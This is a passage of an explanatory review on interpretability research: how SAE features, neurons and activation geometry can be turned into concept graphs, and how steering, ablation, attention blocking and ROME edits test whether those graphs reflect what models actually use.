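People can often name SAE features, which makes them attractive as nodes, but the number of features depends on the size of the SAE. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can change a graph's measures a lot.

Suppose a graph has four unrelated features, and a larger SAE splits one of them into ten. The effect on the similarity matrix depends on when the ten new features fire:

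| Nodes | Effective rank | Spectral gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated features | 4 | 1 |
| One splits into ten that always fire together | 2.2 | 10 |
| One splits into ten that never fire together | 13 | 1 |

The model is the same in all three rows. A researcher who compared two models using SAEs of different sizes could easily mistake the effect of SAE size for a difference in how the models organise their knowledge.

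The features also depend on the SAE's random starting weights, so training the same SAE twice can produce two different sets of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because many concepts don't correspond to single directions.

### Concepts that form curves

An SAE gives each feature one direction. This suits a concept that varies only in strength, but days, years, temperatures and colours form curves or curved surfaces in a model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds and found several in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

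An SAE can represent a circle of days in two ways. The circle lies in a plane, so a few features could span the plane and combine in different amounts for each day. Or each feature could respond to one section of the circle, with the features together covering all of it. There are many equally good ways to divide the circle into sections, so two training runs can produce different features from the same circle.

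When Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations, they got a mixture of the two. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, because several overlapping features covered each part. Some features for calendar years fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade, so someone looking at the features one at a time would not see a timeline.

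This affects the edges as well as the nodes. If one feature fires on "Monday" and another on "Tuesday", they will rarely fire on the same token, so a graph that links features when they fire together would leave them unconnected, even though they belong to the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model from physics to estimate the direct link between two features, after accounting for how often each one fires and for the influence of all the other features. They treat a strong negative link as evidence that two features belong together, since features that exclude each other may represent different values of one concept.

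They compared the Ising links with four other measures, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and the probability that one feature fires when another does both separated the three concepts clearly. The cosine similarity of the features' directions and the correlation between how strongly they fired did not. The test used only nine hand-picked features, but the result is a reason to be careful with graphs based only on the features' directions. The Ising method also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific writing.

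### Back to neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids training a second network. Most researchers had given up on this because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

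In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata couldn't yet explain 2–4%. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had developed from an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

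These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other sea voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Cammarata describes the figures as a broad pointer, not a precise score. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

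*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to draw one graph for the whole model.

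But a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In a graph that links neurons that fire in the same passages, this neuron could connect software with the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A single fact would therefore be a group of nodes in a graph of neurons.

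The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

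However, that result comes from one model. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear function, an analyst has to follow many more of them in a large model.

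Graphs of features and graphs of neurons have so far shown very different structures. Li and colleagues' SAE features formed a few large groups for different kinds of document, while Shilov and colleagues' neurons formed thousands of communities, many with narrow functions. Some of this difference arises because Li and colleagues drew edges between features that fired together, while Shilov and colleagues drew them between neurons that influenced the same predictions.

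### Countries inside the model and in its answers

The October 2026 study *The Culture Within* allows a direct comparison between a model's internal structure and its answers. It uses 9,261 everyday scenarios, each based on a documented custom in one of 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do. Hosts there usually open the present later.

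Each country's vector is the difference between its average activations and the average across all the countries. The researchers took these activations from the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, in one layer near the middle of each model. The distance between two countries is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

Over the 2,775 pairs of countries, the distances in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B had a correlation of 0.86, and each had a correlation of 0.70 with those in Gemma-3-12B. Countries in the same region were somewhat closer together. For the 43 countries covered by the World Values Survey, the distances also correlated with differences in people's answers, at 0.28–0.52, or 0.23–0.44 after removing the effect of geography.

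Some of this agreement may come from the scenarios. Each country has its own set, so the vector for Indonesia reflects the situations in the Indonesian scenarios as well as the name "Indonesia". All three models received the same scenarios, which would make their maps more alike. Computing the same distances from the prompts that don't name a country could test this.

Another of their measures avoids the problem by comparing each scenario with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the activations least in all three models, so the models process a scenario with no named country almost as if it were set in the United States. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the model's advice (correlations of 0.49–0.65 across countries), so this internal measure does predict something about behaviour.

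The map of distances was less informative about the answers. When the prompt also contained a false claim, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the share of Llama's answers that fitted the real custom fell from 58% to 18%, but the distances between countries hardly changed. Their correlation with the original distances was 0.96, about the same as when the prompt stated the true custom (0.95). The shared scenarios probably raise both correlations, but a graph of these distances would have looked nearly the same whether Llama gave good or bad advice.

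Qwen's map changed more, with a correlation of 0.86 with a false claim and 0.94 with a true one. Qwen was also the most resistant to false claims, with 43% of its answers still fitting the custom.

The researchers then blocked attention to the false claim from every later position, so that the models could not use it. They did this for scenarios that the models had answered correctly when given only the country. The share of answers that fitted the real custom rose from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma. The models still had the right information, but the false claim had overridden it. A graph can therefore describe the information in a model accurately and still be a poor guide to what the model will write.

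### Why clear structure may do nothing

Suppose each word's activation consists of two numbers, and the rest of the model uses only the first. If the second number is 10 for every animal and −10 for every tool, the words form two clusters. A probe could separate them without error, but changing the second number would not affect the model's answers.

Something similar can happen in real models. *The Culture Within* found an SAE feature in Qwen that was active when the model resisted a false claim. Across 200 questions, Qwen resisted 46.2% of the time normally, 46.2% with the feature switched off, and 49.5% with it switched on. Switching on a random feature instead gave 46.0%. The feature was a sign that Qwen would resist, but it had little or no effect on resistance.

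Edges can be misleading in the same way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a large weight can connect two components that never interact on real text. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. A graph drawn from the weights alone would include these connections.

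Researchers therefore disagree about what a well-organised graph represents. Some treat it as a map of the model's knowledge, such as Sahu and colleagues, who describe homophily as an intrinsic property of how models organise what they know. Others can argue that the graph mainly summarises the training text, since Prieto and colleagues got clear clusters from word counts without a language model. Both could be right, because a model can learn a structure from its training text and then use it. The remaining disagreement is about whether changing the structure would change the model's answers in the way the graph predicts.

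### Changing one concept

The usual test is to find a direction for a concept, change the activations along it, and see how the output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for the language of the model's text. To remove the language, the researchers measure how far an activation is from the average along the language direction and subtract that amount. If the activation is (5, 2), the average is (1, 0) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (1, 2), which keeps everything except the language. To change the language, they push the activation along the direction. They compare this with an equally large push in a random direction, because any large enough push can disrupt a model.

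To test a concept graph, researchers also need to know how changing one concept affects others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) pushes activations from one concept towards another, then applies the same push to a question the model had answered correctly about a third concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's method scored 0.56 for making the intended change and caused errors on 21% of the questions about third concepts. Random pushes were much worse at making the intended change. These results show that the directions affect the answers. To test a graph, researchers would have to sort the third concepts by their distance from the edited one in the graph and check whether the errors fall mainly on its neighbours.

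Bhalla and colleagues came closer to testing the arrangement itself. They moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The same happened with temperatures and colours. So the positions between named values also affect the output, which is hard to explain if the curve is only a pattern left over from the training text.

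Changing the probabilities of words doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that pushes along concept directions shifted the probabilities of related words as expected, but concluded that reliable control of the generated text would need more work.

### Removing a cluster

Another test is to switch off a group of features and measure the loss (the model's prediction error) for each domain. If the group handles mathematics, switching it off should raise the loss on mathematics much more than on dialogue.

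Any collection of mathematics features will pass this test, because features that never fire in dialogue can't affect dialogue when researchers switch them off. A fairer test compares the group with a random set of features from outside it that fire as often and as strongly on mathematics. Suppose that removing the group raises the loss on mathematics by 2.0 and removing the random set raises it by 1.9. The group's features would then matter to mathematics, but their grouping would account for almost none of the effect.

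Substitution is a stricter test because the model has to give a particular new answer. Deng and colleagues' swaps between countries, such as China and Nigeria, nearly always produced the expected answer, which is good evidence that the model uses those small groups. Neither test has yet been run on Winnicki and colleagues' biology graph.

Lower accuracy after a removal also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information. Most seemed to hide the information instead of removing it.

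### When one edit disturbs everything

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024; ICML 2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues changed single facts in a small transformer trained on a knowledge graph they had designed. The graph had three circles, each containing the same 2,048 invented entities in a different random order. Each fact specified which entity was one to four places to the left or right of another on one of the circles. The transformer learned these facts from random walks on the graph, and its activations also formed the circles. It could work out facts the researchers had held back with 94–99% accuracy, such as that A is to the left of B if B is to the right of A.

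The researchers then used an editing method called ROME, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. They gave the model a wrong neighbour for an entity and varied how far the new answer was from the old one. To measure distortion, they compared the distances between all the entities' activations before and after the edit. The table shows the effects on one of the other circles, which ROME was supposed to leave alone:

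| Steps between old and new answers | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion compared with a one-step edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 12 times |
| 3 | −75.5 | 14 times |
| 4 | −75.4 | 15 times |

Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. The more an edit distorted the activations, the more facts the model lost, and the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

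They found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B after teaching it false claims about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The wrong answers were one to three months away from the right ones, with 36 edits at each distance. As the distance grew, the ring of months in the model's activations gradually lost its shape, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell.

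The edits differed only in where the new answer lay on the circle, and moving it one place further made the damage far worse. This is good evidence that the graph reflects how the model stores its facts, because the effect of distance would otherwise have no obvious explanation.

But the damage didn't follow the graph's edges. A three-step edit lowered accuracy by 75–77 points on all three circles, although their orders are unrelated. The circles share the same entities, so harm to an entity's activations could affect its facts on all of them. The edit may also have been disruptive enough to destroy both the circles and the facts without one loss causing the other. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it. A better test would use edits small enough to leave most facts intact, count the errors at each distance from the edited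 entity, and compare them with the errors from an equally large random change to the weights.
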